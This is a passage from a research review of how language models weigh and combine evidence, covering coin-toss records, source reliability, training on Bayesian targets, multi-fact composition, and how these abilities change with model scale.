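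The researchers looked for the weight of the evidence in the hidden states before any reasoning. Judging by the probability Qwen3.8-27B gave to heads as the next outcome, a record of 64 tosses carried the weight of 21 tosses, and a record of 8 carried the weight of about 2. When they copied the hidden states at the end of the long record into the short one, the short record's weight stayed at about 2. Adding the average difference in hidden states between long and short records didn't raise it either. They conclude that the models keep no count of the evidence and estimate its weight afresh from the text each time. The interventions covered only a few positions and directions, so a count could exist elsewhere.

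Filbry and colleagues found a similar benefit when models could see their earlier answers. They asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as an event and its opposite. In separate conversations, the answers usually broke the laws of probability in more than half of the scenarios. In a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

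Written reasoning doesn't remove the need to compute a value, since the model has to produce each number before it can read it. When a source was 95% accurate and claimed a probability of 25%, Qwen3-32B wrote out 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.50 and reached 26.25%. This shows that the model could work out the product once it had written the numbers with a multiplication sign between them, but not that it had already combined reliability with the claim in its hidden states.

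Written reasoning changed the weight of a summary from 23 to 65 in Qwen3-32B and from 107 to 67 in Qwen3.8-27B, even though a summary already states the counts. So the effect of writing here can't be explained by counting the heads, though counting could help when a model reads a long record and may lack the total. Writing supplied the calculation, or at least brought the counts to where the model needed them. This fits the hypothesis for direct answers, but it also fits a model that combines the inputs with the wrong weights.

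### Training on the correct updates

Another way to test whether a direct answer can contain the product is to train a model to produce it. Huang and colleagues did this with reports that support or oppose a claim, from sources whose past successes and failures appear in the prompt. They start by treating every reliability as equally likely, so a source with c correct and f false past reports should change the log-odds by

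agreement × log((c + 1)/(f + 1))

A source with seven correct reports and one false one gets a weight of log 4, or 1.39. This is less than the 1.95 for a source known to be right 7/8 of the time, because eight checks leave some doubt about the first source's true reliability.

The prompts also specify whether a report is a new observation or a copy of an earlier one. A copy should have no effect, so the full update is agreement times weight times a factor that is 1 for new evidence and 0 for a copy. The score is again the log-odds of YES against NO in a direct answer.

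Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini were each trained in two ways. The simpler method used the exact Bayesian probability as the target for each prompt. The fuller method also penalized the model when its scores for related prompts did not differ by the right amount. On new subjects, source names and arrangements of reports, the root-mean-square error in Qwen3-4B's update was 0.68 after the simpler training and 0.40 after the fuller training, a reduction of 41%. For Phi-4-mini, the error was 0.75 after the simpler training and 0.41 after the fuller training, a reduction of 44%.

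The clearest evidence for an interaction comes from pairs of prompts in which the same author reports the same result, once as a copy and once as a new observation. The model's scores for the two prompts should differ by the effect of the new observation. The models produced only 3% and 7% of the correct difference after the simpler training, but 78% and 77% after the fuller training. Only the fuller training included copies of this kind, so those examples may explain some of the improvement.

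Small models can therefore learn to make a report's effect on their direct answers depend on another fact in the prompt. This agrees with the flight experiment, in which Gemma 2 learned from Bayesian training to multiply beliefs by the features of a flight. But it doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect. The 41–44% improvement is also relative to other trained models, and an average error doesn't separate the effects of reliability and agreement. So a model could reduce its error by learning to ignore copies while still giving good and weak sources similar weights.

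### Same knowledge, different combinations

Ordinary training can leave two models with similar knowledge but very different abilities to combine it. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare the dates of historical events. They counted a wrong comparison as a failure to combine facts only if the model answered each sub-question correctly and gave consistent, correct answers to differently worded questions about each fact.

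| Model | Main method of later training | Stability of separate facts | Failures with two facts | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | rewards for correct answers | 87.7% | 0% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | feedback from people | 89.9% | 12% | 25 |
| DeepHermes-3 | imitation of written reasoning | 88.0% | 47% | 19 |

With only 17 cases, a true failure rate of nearly 20% could produce no failures, so the gap between the first two models is uncertain. The gap between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 is too large to dismiss as chance, but those models also differ in their original training.

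A more controlled experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the same questions for each type of training. The failure rate with four facts was 69.8% before training. It fell to 63.8% when the model learned to imitate correct answers, but rose to 76.9% when it learned to imitate written reasoning as well. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, reduced it to 24.5%. Separate facts remained about equally stable throughout.

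The gain depended on the number of facts in the training questions. Reinforcement learning on questions with two and four facts reduced failures on eight-fact questions only from 81.1% to 74.2%, so the model had not learned a method that worked equally well for longer problems. A run with more training that also included eight-fact questions reduced those failures to 36.0%.

These failures are less relevant to the hypothesis than they seem. To decide which of two events came first, a model only has to subtract one date from the other and check the sign, which an additive rule can do. The standard prompt also asked for one to four sentences of reasoning, so the answers were not direct. Longer reasoning corrected 23 of 32 Qwen3-8B failures, but this only shows the benefit of longer reasoning over brief reasoning. Yu and colleagues also judged that 28% of the failures they reviewed were scoring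 or format problems.

### Does a combination have to appear in training?

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, also controlled the original training by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography included details such as a birthday, a university and a friend. The models had to answer in a single pass. Without special training examples, they correctly answered up to 97% of questions about a single fact, but only about 1% of questions such as "When was X's friend born?" Models with 124 million to 774 million parameters did equally badly.

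The researchers then added sentences that combined two facts, but only for some of the people. The best mixture raised accuracy on two-step questions to 76% for people who had appeared in such sentences, even if they were left out of the later question-answering training. For people who had not appeared in them, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% under every mixture. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts.

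Accuracy also depended on whether the added sentences named the friend. It remained at about 2% when they always did, but rose to at least 54% when they went straight from a person to the friend's birthday. Examples that stated the intermediate value did not teach the models to answer without it. This is a reason to doubt that a model trained on written reasoning will learn to produce the same result in a direct answer.

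This result may not carry over to testimony, where it would mean that a model could weigh only the sources it had seen weighed during training. These models had to recall the facts from training, while a testimony prompt states them. The models that Huang and colleagues trained could handle source names they had never seen, so updating from facts in a prompt can transfer to new sources. The birthday questions also form a chain, in which the first answer determines the second question, and no step requires reversing a sign.

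### Larger models

Two studies appear to disagree about scale. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found that larger models updated more coherently. They tested base models from five families, with up to about 14 billion parameters. For each piece of evidence, they compared how far the log-odds between two possibilities moved with how far they should have moved, given the model's own probabilities for that evidence.

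The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and the actual changes. It rose from 0.66 in a Llama 3 model with 1.2 billion parameters to 0.74 in one with 8 billion. Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

A correlation ignores the overall size of the updates, so a model that halved every update would score the same as one that made them in full. The slopes measure size, and a slope of 1 is correct. The smallest and largest models in each family had slopes between 0.30 and 0.48, so they moved less than half as far as they should have. Larger models usually had steeper slopes. Noise in the answers would not normally explain the shortfall, because it lowers the correlation more than the slope.

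The weight w, however, depends on how strongly a model responds to new evidence compared with old. Suppose a model gives 64 old tosses their proper effect but moves only half as far as it should after 16 new ones. S is then half its correct value, so the old tosses count as 128, but the correlation between expected and actual updates does not change. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, the weights were wrong by an average factor of 2.1 in the models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in those with 122 to 397 billion.

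The studies also differ in what they treat as correct. Imran and colleagues compare a model with its own probabilities, so a model that misjudges every piece of evidence can score well if it is consistent. The coin study compares models with an external answer. The models tested by Imran and colleagues also had no assistant training, while all nine in the coin study did. The two results are therefore compatible, since larger models may update more consistently without giving evidence the right weight.

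Neither result shows that scale produces the signed product. In the earlier example with sources of reliability 0.9 and 0.6, the best additive rule has a correlation of 0.82 with the Bayesian updates, even though it treats the sources alike. The highest coefficient Imran and colleagues list for the largest models in each family is 0.74. A higher coefficient could come from better judgments of which side the evidence supports, with no improvement in how reliability changes the evidence's effect.

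Some newer proprietary models did much better on the coin task. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol gave a record of 64 tosses the weight of 67 to 72 tosses and a summary the weight of 39 to 49. In the same question format, Qwen3-235B gave the record a weight of 16 to 18 and the summary 44 to 103. Gemini 4 Argon's weights were between 58 and 64, though it used reasoning tokens on 5% of the prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight of 66, but its reasoning cannot be switched off. The companies have not published the sizes of these models or how they compute their answers, so the improvement could come from scale, training or hidden reasoning.
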